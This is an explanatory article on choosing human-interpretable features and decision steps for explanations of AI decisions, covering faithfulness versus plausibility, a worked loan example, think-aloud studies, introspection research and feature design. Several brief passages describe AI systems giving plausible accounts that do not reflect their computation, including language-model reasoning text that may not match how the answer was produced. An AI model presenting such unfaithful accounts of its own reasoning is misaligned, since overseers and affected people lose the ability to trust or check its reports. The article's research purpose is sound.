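# Choosing human-interpretable features and decision steps for explanations of AI decisions

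## Explanations, the models they describe and the people who read them

An explanation of an AI decision is an account, for a human reader, of why an AI system produced a particular output, such as why a bank's software turned down a loan application or why an image program labelled a bird as one species and not another. Researchers call the study of such accounts explainable AI. The field grew quickly in the 2010s, as interest spread in using models that learn from data for lending, medicine and criminal justice. Many of these models turn an input into an answer through a very long chain of arithmetic, and nobody can read a reason directly from it. Somebody has to put the arithmetic into other terms, and how they choose and arrange those terms limits what the reader can learn.

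An explanation of an AI decision can match the model's computation without matching the reasoning a person would use on the same task, and vice versa. It can also differ from both when they agree with each other. Evidence about whether the explanation matches one therefore does not settle whether it matches the other.

### One refused loan

In an invented example, a woman applies for a loan at a bank where a model now decides instead of a loan officer. The officer first worked out what share of the applicant's monthly income would go on debt payments, including the new loan. If it was more than 40%, he concluded that the applicant could not afford the loan and refused it. Otherwise he counted the applicant's missed payments over the past two years, and if there was more than one, he concluded that the applicant was unreliable and refused. Everyone else got the loan. The model adds up points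 instead, and the bank lends to anyone who scores ten or more.

| Feature | This applicant | Officer's use of it | Model's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $4,000 | Needed for the debt share | +20 (5 per $1,000) |
| Monthly debt payments | $1,800 | 45% of income, over the limit | None |
| Missed payments | 0 | Within the limit | 0 (−2 for each) |
| Age of car | 12 years | None | −12 (−1 per year) |
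| Time in current job | 8 months | None | None |

The model's total is 8, two points short. The officer would also have refused, but for an unrelated reason, the 45%.

Suppose the bank writes to the applicant that debt payments would take 45% of her income and that the limit is 40%. The officer would have reasoned exactly this way, but the explanation is false of the model, whose formula doesn't include debt. If she pays off debts until the share falls to 35% and applies again, she will still score 8 and the bank will refuse her again.

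The bank could instead write that she gained 20 points for her income and lost 12 for her car's age, and that approval requires 10. This describes the model exactly, but it resembles nothing the officer would have thought and may well strike the applicant as absurd. Or the bank could blame her eight months in the job. She might easily believe that, since it sounds like something a bank would care about, but neither the officer nor the model used it.

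The car is a plausible example. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, uses "age of automobile" as an example in *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the rules on notices to refused applicants. A lender that relies on a scoring system must disclose the actual reasons for a refusal, even where the applicant may not see how a factor relates to creditworthiness.

### The parts of an explanation format

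The letters differ in format as well as content. An explanation's format consists of the features that may appear in it, the way it may combine them, and the intermediate steps it may show. A feature is a property of the case, such as income. The car explanation adds up its features and applies a single cut-off at the end, with no intermediate steps. The debt explanation compares a ratio with a limit, and it can include the decision step that she cannot afford the loan between the numbers and the refusal. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed a similar breakdown into the basic units of an explanation, their number, how they build on one another and how they interact.

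Legal rules on credit already differ on which format an explanation needs. US lenders can comply by naming features alone; the CFPB lets them write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) requires more. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its summary of its ruling on an Austrian credit check, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not sufficiently concise or intelligible.

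Formats differ in expressive power, which is the range of reasoning procedures they can represent within a size people can follow. As a working definition, we can write a person's procedure as a function that takes a case x to intermediate conclusions s₁(x), …, sₖ(x) and an answer d(x). A format can express that procedure at size B if it contains at least one explanation, no larger than B, that gives the same answer through the same intermediate conclusions for every case x in the task. A table that lists the officer's verdict for every combination of debt share and missed payments would reproduce all his answers, but it would omit the intermediate conclusion "cannot afford it" and be too long for people to read in full.

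A points format fails this test for the loan officer, even with his own two features, debt share and missed payments. He approves an applicant with a 40% debt share and one missed payment, and refuses an applicant with 41% and none. One percentage point of debt must therefore deduct more points than a missed payment. He also refuses an applicant with a 10% share and two missed payments, so a missed payment must deduct more points than thirty percentage points of debt. No set of weights that deducts points for debt can meet both conditions. Adding points lets a strength on one feature make up for a weakness on the other, which the officer does not allow. The format would work if the designer added the feature "fails at least one test", but only because that feature contains the officer's rule.

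People's own reasoning raises the same difficulty. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Ten of them used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature nonlinearly. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five to ten years, the life expectancy on dialysis that the interviewers had mentioned. Others cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many. Earlier systems in this area mostly fitted linear models, which are points formats. Twenty interviews cannot establish how common such rules are, but they show that a linear format on the raw features does not fit how some people reason.

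"A size people can follow" is harder to define. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help an applicant, but length is not the only factor. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) had people use explanations to predict a system's response, verify a suggested response, and work out whether a change in the input would alter the suggested response's correctness. Newly defined concepts affected their performance more than repeated mentions of a variable did. "Debt share" is a new concept for an applicant who has never met it, but the officer already knows it.

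The limit thus depends on the reader. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient the main indications behind a diagnosis but takes colleagues through the technical reasoning from symptoms and test results. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the reader's available time matters, since someone making a decision at the bedside has only moments to read an explanation, while a scientist may have days.

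### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity to human reasoning

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and researchers often measure it by agreement with reasons that people have marked. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that many authors conflated the two or didn't say which one they were evaluating. Their example is a model with a separate text generator that has learned from human explanations. The generator's output will tend to read like a human explanation, but it isn't guaranteed to reflect how the model reached its decision. The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility has since become standard. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey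 of large general-purpose models, uses the two as categories for evaluating explanations.

The debt explanation is plausible but unfaithful, while the car explanation is faithful but implausible to most applicants. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a more extreme version of the second failure. A natural language autoencoder has one component that turns a model's internal activity into text and another that rebuilds the activity from that text. Training could in principle produce a private code that the second component decodes perfectly but no human can read.

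Fidelity to human reasoning is something else again. It is how closely an explanation's features, combination and steps match those that people use on the task. The job explanation shows why plausibility cannot stand in for it: the applicant finds it convincing, and the officer never reasoned that way. The reverse also happens. If the officer had really been going by the firmness of a handshake, an accurate account of his reasoning would have persuaded nobody. (In much of the technical literature "fidelity" on its own means how well a simplified model reproduces the original model's outputs, which is a matter of faithfulness.)

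All three properties come in degrees. A letter that gave weights to income, debt and missed payments would use the officer's features but combine them wrongly and give no steps. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a yes-or-no standard for faithfulness is unproductive, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, and the loss will be noticeable for some inputs. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or kind of input. The car explanation avoids this problem only because the model is tiny.

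It also matters whether an explanation is built into the model or produced afterward. A built-in explanation uses the same quantities from which the model computes its answer. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that examines a finished model and estimates what mattered. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) gives a strict version of the built-in kind. The model must itself produce a weight for each readable feature, and a simple function of the weights and features must yield the output. The loan model qualifies because it only multiplies and adds. The paper argues against relying on estimates because no method can recover an explanation that the model never contained.

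Jacovi and Goldberg are warier and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. They cite attention, a mechanism by which a neural network weights parts of its input. Researchers took these weights for a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that.

Even a sound built-in explanation is only guaranteed to match the model. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguish two problems. The first is that many systems give explanations that nobody can verify against the underlying process. Interpretable models avoid this problem, but they may still have the second, which is reasoning in a way that is foreign to the people who use them, as the loan model does.

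### How people explain things to one another

Designers of explanations have often relied on their own sense of what makes a good one. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, objected to this and reviewed what philosophy, psychology and cognitive science had found about everyday explanation, drawing on more than 250 publications.

Miller's most important finding is that everyday explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, which Miller calls the foil, and they often don't state the foil. The loan applicant may be asking why the bank refused her when it lent to a neighbour whose car is just as old. The neighbour earns $5,000 a month and scores 13, so the answer is income. Or she may be asking why the bank refused her now after approving her two years ago on the same salary. Her car was ten years old then and she scored exactly 10,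 so the answer is the car. Both answers are faithful, but neither answers the other question.

Everyday explanations are also selective. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes, with some bias, and use the foil to help them choose. One method the CFPB accepts for selecting reasons is similar. The lender finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed. Miller also found that causes satisfy people better than probabilities do, and that explaining is social because the explainer fits the explanation to what the listener already believes.

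The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whose work Miller reviews, don't accept that every why-question implies a foil. They hold that curious people also ask plain questions, which call for an unbroken causal chain. An explainer who selects which causes to give can mislead. Miller notes that if the aim is to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation could serve the explainer better than the true cause. He distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. The debt letter is a justification written as an explanation.

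### Reasons for wanting a match, and the main worry

One reason for an explanation to follow human reasoning is that people can then check the model's reasoning for errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations are needed where designers cannot write down everything they want from a system, such as every way it might fail or everything that would make it unfair. A person can then inspect the reasoning itself, which is easier in familiar terms. For example, an officer who reads the car explanation sees at once that debt is missing. The explanation must still show where the model's reasoning differs from the officer's, because one that always repeated his own reasoning would have hidden the fault.

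Explanations can also be used for teaching. Miller considers learning the primary function of explanation, and a trainee can learn most readily from steps he could carry out himself on the next application. An applicant may want to contest the decision. The CJEU held that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge it, but an applicant who relied on the debt letter would challenge the wrong thing. The court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result.

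Some people want a system that reasons as they do. Keswani and colleagues asked 150 US participants to compare equally accurate systems, and 86.6% could imagine preferring one that reasons like a thoughtful, informed person. It was easy to agree, because one imaginable scenario was enough and the alternative was described unflatteringly as possibly "foreign". When asked about 16 specific domains, a statistically significant majority preferred the human-like system in five, including medical allocation, bail and military targeting. These stated preferences don't show whether such explanations improve decisions. A system that reasons differently may also catch errors that people miss, and some critics argue that trust should rest mainly on performance.

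The main worry is that a human-like explanation may misdescribe the model. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it has legal consequences and gives the judge no reason to doubt it. The same risk arises when a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that such text can describe a valid path to the solution without being the computation that produced the answer.

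Readers cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning by judging how sensible it sounds, and researchers cannot observe that reasoning directly to check. Researchers rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results across models and tasks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

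## Finding out how people reason about a task

Researchers need a record of how people reason to measure fidelity to human reasoning. The loan officer's procedure was easy to write down because he is a hypothetical example. A real officer, when describing his own procedure, might leave out a step he no longer notices or recite the bank's manual instead of saying what he does.

A useful record lists the features a person uses, the order in which they check them, how they combine them and when they stop. The loan officer stops at the first failed test, so if an applicant fails because her debt share is 50%, he never checks her missed payments. An explanation that cited those payments would misdescribe his reasoning.

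### Thinking aloud

The most direct method is a think-aloud study, in which the researcher picks cases that call for the reasoning of interest and asks participants to say whatever comes to mind while solving them. The researcher records and transcribes each session, splits the transcript into statements, and categorizes each one, for example as "mentions debt" or "rejects the applicant". Two people independently categorize the statements in some of the same transcripts. If they often disagree, the categories depend too much on individual interpretation.

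Backlund's thesis, *General practitioners' decision-making on drug treatment of hypercholesterolaemia*, applied the method to family doctors deciding whether to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The doctors read about a patient on successive computer screens and said all their thoughts aloud. The coding recorded whether each statement favoured or disfavoured the drug, which information it referred to and what kind of thinking it expressed. The coding shows which features count and in which direction, but not which facts the doctors would have looked for first, because the screens fixed the order.

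Talking might itself change how people reason. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can voice what they are already attending to without altering it, because the information is already in short-term memory. Asking people to explain their thinking can change it, because they may have to come up with reasons they would not otherwise have considered. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, tested this prediction on 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), while people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

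There are exceptions. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, found that thinking aloud improved older adults' performance on Raven's Matrices, a test of finding patterns in abstract figures. But the general result is still a good reason for researchers to ask "what are you thinking?" rather than "why?" An officer who has to justify every refusal may reason more carefully than usual, and the record will then describe that more careful procedure instead of his ordinary one.

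Protocols also have gaps. According to Ericsson and Simon, practice makes a process automatic, so that only its result reaches short-term memory. An officer with twenty years' experience may glance at a file and think only "no". People also tend to fall silent when a task gets hard, which is often when their reasoning is most interesting. So if a step is missing from a protocol, that is weak evidence that the person skipped it.

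### The Game of 24 study

Hand coding takes so long that traditional think-aloud studies often had only one or a few participants. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated most of the work. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Participants had three minutes for each of ten problems, and a voice detector reminded them to talk when they went quiet. The researchers discarded more than a fifth of the trials, mostly because the transcript contained nothing relevant, which left 4,947 traces from 541 people.

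A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a search graph. Each node is the set of numbers still available, and each edge is an operation. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 6 and 7. A player who says "seven minus one is six" moves to the node 2, 6, 6. Subtracting 2 from one of the sixes leaves 4 and 6, which multiply to 24. A player who begins with "I need a four and a six" has set a subgoal, which appears as an edge running backward from 24. The graph also keeps the order in which the player tried things, including dead ends.

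As a check, two of the researchers coded the same 50 randomly chosen trials by hand. They measured disagreement as the number of changes needed to turn one coder's graph into the other's, adjusted for size. All seven language models they tested agreed with the human coders less than the humans agreed with each other, although the ranges overlapped substantially for the best three. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed. The human coders needed more than eight hours each on average. At that rate, coding the full set would take 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model the researchers chose, coded everything in under two hours for $74.

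The traces contain information that the answers alone do not. People solved only 20% of the problems that required division, against 59% of the others, and 47% of those who failed the division problems had never tried dividing. Many of these failures thus came from not considering division. Only 9% of trials contained a subgoal, so an explanation that worked backward from 24 would differ from how most people search, even if it were easy to follow.

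A separate group of 60 people played without instructions to talk. They solved 53% of their trials, compared with 49% for those told to talk on the same problems, a difference just short of statistical significance. They were also about seven seconds faster. The same problems were hard for both groups, so Wurgaft and colleagues found no sign that talking had changed how people reasoned.

The graphs limit what researchers can learn from the study. A remark such as "There has to be some multiplication here" fits none of the operations, so the graphs omit it. Like an explanation format, a coding scheme can express only some kinds of reasoning, and one that can represent only searching will make people's reasoning look like searching.

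### Inferring a procedure from many judgments

Policy capturing does without people's accounts of their thinking and works from their decisions. The researcher writes many cases in which the features vary, has one person judge them all, and fits a statistical model to the judgments. The usual choice is a linear regression:

judgment ≈ b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is a feature of the case, and each b is the weight the person appears to give it. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, used this method, also called judgement analysis, to model the decisions of a group of family doctors, with a separate model for each doctor. Harries described such models as paramorphic, meaning that they capture how a doctor's judgments depend on the information, though the doctor may not do the same arithmetic.

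An example shows why that caution is needed. A researcher has six of the loan officer's decisions but doesn't know his rule. She fits a formula that gives an applicant one point for each percentage point of debt share and ten for each missed payment, where a total above 40 means refusal.

| Debt share | Missed payments | Officer's decision | Points | Formula's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | Lend | 20 | Lend |
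| 30% | 1 | Lend | 40 | Lend |
| 35% | 0 | Lend | 35 | Lend |
| 35% | 2 | Refuse | 55 | Refuse |
| 45% | 0 | Refuse | 45 | Refuse |
| 50% | 1 | Refuse | 60 | Refuse |

The formula and the officer's real rule, with its limits of 40% and one missed payment, both get all six right, so the table gives no reason to prefer either. Real judgments can be just as ambiguous. Regressions and short ordered rules have fitted the same physicians' judgments equally well.

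Better-chosen cases would show where the formula and the officer disagree. An applicant with a 10% debt share and two missed payments scores 30, which is low enough for a loan under the formula, but the officer refuses. An applicant with a 38% share and one missed payment scores 48, which is too high for a loan under the formula, but the officer approves it. The researcher could adjust the weights, but no points formula on these two features matches the officer's decisions for every applicant.

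People can reason differently and still make the same decisions. An officer who checked missed payments first would lend to the same people, but he would look at different facts. He would also call an applicant who fails both tests unreliable, whereas the first officer would say that she cannot afford the loan. To find the order of the checks, the researcher needs evidence besides the decisions. She could track the officer's gaze or hide each fact until he asks for it.

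Researchers can also fit several decision procedures to each person's choices and compare how well they fit. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies, with nine attributes for each option. They compared a weighted sum with six alternatives built from common shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute. Only 40% of participants used the weighted sum. Fitting only a weighted sum would still have produced weights for the other 60%, even though they chose in a different way.

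### Interviewing experts

A running commentary and a list of decisions can both leave out some knowledge, such as what an expert would do in a rare case. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods that use structured interviews and observation to describe the knowledge and decisions behind skilled work. An interviewer might ask the loan officer to go through one difficult application in order, and ask at each decision what he had noticed, what else he had considered and what would have changed his mind.

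The questions should concern a particular case. Reiter, Cawsey and colleagues, in *Knowledge Acquisition for Content Selection*, learned this while building a system to write letters that encourage people to stop smoking. They asked an expert how such letters should be structured. When he later wrote letters for particular smokers, their structure differed from the one he had described, and he found it hard to reconcile the two. The researchers think that direct questions tend to elicit textbook knowledge, and that experts find it hard to describe in the abstract the working knowledge they use every day.

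In the same project, experts thought aloud while they wrote. This showed that they often classified the patient before they started writing, a decision step the researchers had missed when they analysed the finished letters. The method still left some choices unexplained. For example, one expert gave figures for the cost of smoking but not for the health risks, and the researchers would have had to question him again to find out why. Reiter and colleagues also regretted letting the experts pick smokers' questionnaires at random, and planned in future to choose cases that covered the range of possible inputs.

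Interviews take a lot of experts' time and depend on memory. Ericsson and Simon point out that people cannot answer a hypothetical question from memory, because they never did the reasoning involved. When the officer is asked what would have changed his mind, he has to work out an answer on the spot, and the researcher should check it by having him decide a case with that change.

### How far people can report their own reasoning

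Interviews and think-aloud studies assume that people can report on their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that they often can't. In one of their studies, 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

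Another study tested where people's reports about their own reasoning come from. Participants read a long job application in which the researchers had varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Their reports correlated 0.94 with the facts' true effects for intelligence, but only −0.31 to 0.14 for likability, sympathy and flexibility. For each quality, other people who saw only a short description of each fact guessed its effects about as accurately as the participants did. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying shared theories about what influences people. On their view, even an accurate report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

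Ericsson and Simon replied that most of these studies had asked for information that people never had in mind. In the job study, a fact's true effect was the difference between groups who had read different versions, a comparison no participant had made. Many of the questions were also "why" questions, which people can answer without consulting their memory.

The two sides drew different lessons from the same experiment. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third reported that the hint had helped. Ericsson and Simon noted that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did mention the hint, which suggests that people remember the steps they were aware of. Nisbett and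 Wilson noted that Maier gave some people a useless hint before the useful one, and all of them credited the useless one, which suggests that people are poor judges of which step led to the solution.

That division matters for explanations, and the two papers disagree about it less than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking, and decision steps are results of this kind. Ericsson and Simon had strong evidence that reports made during a task are accurate. In one card-sorting experiment, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But sorting cards by a rule is much simpler than most work that AI systems do. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence mostly concerns causes, and they admit to choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong.

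Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. Morris and colleagues have since applied Nisbett and Wilson's observer test to ordinary choices. After making 100 choices, participants stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between a person's stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for movies. About half the people in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights less accurately than the person did.

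These results show that people can know their own weights when they can see the attributes and are deliberately comparing them. The experiment did not vary influences like the position of the stockings, so it provides little evidence about those. People were less accurate about their method than about their weights. Their reports of which shortcuts they had used matched the fitted models only loosely, with standardised coefficients of 0.22 to 0.27. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025) suggests testing whether training people to attend to their own thinking makes such reports more accurate.

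For now, it makes sense to use people's reports to list candidate features and steps, and then use their decisions to test the list. If the officer says he considers time in the current job, the researcher can give him pairs of applications that differ only in that. If his decision never changes, the feature probably doesn't belong in the record. An influence that nobody would think to report, such as the order of the files on his desk, needs a separate experiment.

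### Whose reasoning to use

A good record of one person's reasoning may not fit another person. Evans, Harries and Dennis (1995) found that most of the family doctors they studied were less likely to treat smokers, but some were more likely to. Backlund (2004), in *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, found a similar split in think-aloud protocols, where smoking counted in favour of the drug for some doctors and against it for others.

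Averaging people's weights would hide their disagreement. If half the doctors add ten points for smoking and half subtract ten, the average weight is zero. An explanation based on that average would leave smoking out, even though every doctor uses it. Researchers therefore need to model people separately and look for groups who reason alike before they settle on a standard.

One option is to follow a single expert. The designers of NEOMYCIN, a program for teaching medical diagnosis, did this with a physician. This gives a consistent target. Reiter and colleagues could find plausible rules behind any one expert's letters, but no consistent set of rules that covered all five experts' letters. Experts also make mistakes. In Backlund's thesis, doctors and medical students working without risk calculators underestimated patients' risk, especially when it was high. Evans and colleagues suggest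 that doctors may ignore risk factors they understand well because combining them intuitively is too complex. An explanation that closely followed such doctors' reasoning would leave out the same factors.

A written guideline avoids some of these errors, and anyone can look it up. But Backlund found that doctors did not strictly follow guideline rules, so an explanation that matches the guideline may not match how any doctor thinks. The typical user's reasoning is a reasonable standard when users do the task themselves, such as choosing a home. It works badly for loan decisions, because most applicants have never had to approve or reject a loan and so have no procedure for an explanation to match.

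The purpose of the explanation can narrow the choice of which reasoning it should follow. If a doctor will use it to check the system's reasoning, it should suit the way that doctor reasons. If it treats smoking in the opposite way from the doctor, it needs to make that difference obvious. A trainee needs an expert's procedure, including the steps the expert no longer notices. For someone contesting a decision, the most useful thing to see is the rule the institution was supposed to apply.

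Experts can also settle on a standard together. Reiter and colleagues had three of their five experts discuss points where the letters differed, such as whether to admit that smoking has benefits. The experts decided that letters to people who were not yet ready to quit should mention the benefits, but only in a sentence or two. They agreed on every question, usually quickly, and were willing to depart from what they had done in their own letters. The researchers had not expected this and thought they might have been lucky in their experts.

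## Choosing features that people can understand and use

A model often stores familiar features in a form people would not recognise. The loan applicant could follow the letter about her car because the model added up ordinary quantities, such as dollars and years. If the model had stored her income as 0.41 on a rescaled range and the car's age under the name "x12", she would not have understood a letter in those terms, even though the model would still only have multiplied and added.

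*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model is only as interpretable as its features. The evidence comes from five projects with experts who had no training in machine learning. In one, social workers had to decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A linear model, one of the easiest kinds to explain, gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. It used more than 400 hand-designed features based on demographic data, criminal records and earlier reports. When the researchers showed the social workers how much each feature had contributed to a score, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from the model or the type of explanation. Some features had confusing wording, such as "role of child is sibling: false". Others seemed unrelated to abuse, such as whether the family received food aid.

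Many researchers would have called these features interpretable. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers from leading conferences and journals that mentioned interpretable features. Researchers claimed to have produced such features in 49 of the papers but defined the term concretely in only 18 of those. The 106 papers contained 30 definitions, some very brief. Seven of these counted a feature as interpretable if people had selected or designed it, or would have picked something similar, a standard that the child welfare features meet.

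### Properties of a useful feature

Zytek and colleagues replace the word "interpretable" with a list of properties. Three matter mainly to the people who build models. A predictive feature correlates with the outcome, a model-compatible feature is in a format the model can accept, and a model-ready feature is in the exact form the developers trained the model on. The properties in the table below matter more to people who use a model's output in their work.

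| Property | Requirement | Example that has it | Example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readers can tell what the words refer to | Age | x12 |
| Human-worded | Readers would naturally put it this way | Gender: male | Gender is male: true |
| Understandable | It is a real-world quantity that readers can reason about | Horsepower | Logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | Readers have reason to think it bears on the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed | Colour, for a car's top speed |
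| Abstract concept | It combines measurements into an idea that readers already use | Participation in a course | Hours of video watched |
| Trackable | Readers can trace the value to the raw data | Average heart rate, shown with the original signal | An estimate that silently replaces a missing reading |
| Simulatable | Readers could recalculate the value themselves | Total miles travelled per year | "Test grade over time" |

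"Test grade over time" does not meet the last criterion because it could mean the slope of a student's grades or the gap between the latest grade and the average. A human-worded feature is always readable, and a simulatable one is always trackable. Apart from these two dependencies, a feature can have some of the properties without the others. For example, the age of the applicant's car is readable, human-worded and understandable, but she would probably not find it meaningful.

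Meaningful features are not always predictive, and vice versa. One child welfare expert noticed that the model lowered the risk score when both parents' dates of birth were missing, "which I can't imagine is protective". The expert understood the feature but not why it would lower the risk score. If the designers left the feature out of the explanation, they would hide something the model had used. If they retrained the model without it, they might lose accuracy, and possibly a real pattern that nobody had noticed. Showing the feature is the best choice when the reader's job is to check the model.

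Readers with other jobs may need features with other properties. According to Zytek and colleagues, the social workers wanted meaningful features because they trusted their own way of deciding and did not intend to change it much. People who hope to learn something new about their field may be satisfied with features that are only understandable.

The list comes from five projects, and the researchers do not present it as complete. There is also little evidence about how to measure the properties. Only one of the 106 papers directly measured how interpretable features were to users. In that study, 35 people tried to calculate each feature's value for new data from its definition and formula, which tests only whether the feature is simulatable.

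### Converting a record into readable form

Developers usually transform data to suit the model, which often makes features harder to read. Explaining a decision may require reversing these transformations or applying new ones. Zytek and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of 30-by-30-metre patches of a forest in Colorado, used to predict each patch's forest type. The table below shows one patch's features before and after conversion.

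| Value before conversion | Conversion | Value a reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized elevation: 0.784 | Multiply by 280 m and add 2,959 m | Elevation: 3,179 m |
| Elevation: 3,179 m | Look up the ecological zone | Elevation zone: subalpine |
| Rawah: false; Neota: false; Comanche Peak: true; Cache la Poudre: false | Keep the name marked true | Wilderness area: Comanche Peak |
| Distance to water: 450 m horizontally, 56 m vertically | √(450² + 56²) | Distance to water: 453 m |
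| Hillshade index: 156 at 9 am, 231 at noon, 211 at 3 pm | Add the three and choose a category | Light level: high |

Standardizing a feature means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. The first row's numbers use the average elevation of about 2,959 metres and standard deviation of about 280 metres that the sample records imply. Developers standardize because some models are sensitive to scale. They split the wilderness area into four true-or-false features because many models cannot take a category as input.

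Undoing either step loses no information, so an explanation can use the readable version and remain exactly as faithful. Replacing elevation with a zone, however, discards the exact elevation. Another patch in the dataset, at 3,123 metres, is also subalpine. A linear model that used elevation would give the two patches different scores, and an explanation that mentioned only the zone could not show why.

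The light level can hide even more. If a model multiplies each of the three hillshade values by a weight and adds the results, the unweighted sum of the values can replace them only if the weights are equal. For example, if the model adds a point for each unit of morning light, subtracts one for each unit of afternoon light and ignores noon, this patch gets 156 − 211 = −55 points. A patch with the morning and afternoon values swapped gets +55, although both patches have the same "high" light level.

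Someone could also exploit this deliberately. Zytek and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that raises a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending if he is black. Its developer could hide the effect of race on the score by including race in a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors". An abstract concept is therefore safest when the model itself uses it to compute its answer. If the concept appears only in the explanation, readers should be able to see which features it combines and how the model weighted each one.

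### Raw data, summaries and abstract concepts

A designer also has to decide how much to process the data before showing it. Zytek and colleagues' projects point in different directions here.

In one project, security analysts were looking for computers infected with malware that generates a long list of internet domain names and tries them one by one to reach the attacker, who has registered one of them. The model's features were summaries, such as how many lookups had failed and how random the names looked. The analysts found the raw log entries more useful, because they next had to investigate specific domain names. Heart surgeons who wanted to predict complications also found some averages harder to interpret than the original signals. But in online education, the most useful features were abstractions such as participation, which is based on how many hours of video a student has watched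 and what homework they have attempted.

These examples suggest that the right level depends on what readers do next and which data they already know how to read. An analyst can act on a domain name, while a teacher with a very large online class can't read every student's activity log and already thinks in terms of participation. But the projects differed in many other ways, and none tested the same explanation at several levels. When readers' needs vary, an explanation can present the abstract concept first and link it to the raw data.

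Consumers seem to want more specific features in explanations of some decisions than of others. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, asked 216 people to choose between pairs of explanations. For targeted advertisements, they tended to prefer general features, such as an interest in fashion, to the names of particular websites, but for refused loans they preferred specific features. In a second study, 960 people also preferred specific features for loans, regardless of the loan's size or whether the bank had granted it. Participants judged what a fictional customer would prefer, and the researchers didn't test whether participants understood the preferred explanations better than the alternatives.

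### How many concepts people can handle

Participants in a study by Ramon and colleagues mostly preferred explanations with six features to ones with three, so people don't always prefer the shortest explanation. Explanations of image classifiers often use far more than six features. They describe a picture in terms of concepts such as "bed" or "sky", and common methods draw on between 112 and 1,197 concepts.

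In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can use so many concepts. They recruited 125 people online and showed most of them photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants marked which concepts were present, and a formula turned their marks into a score for each of four scene types, such as bedroom. The participants then guessed which scene type the model had predicted. Another group saw ten example images for each scene type instead of concepts.

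| Explanation | Median time per image | Share of present concepts recognised | Accuracy in predicting the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
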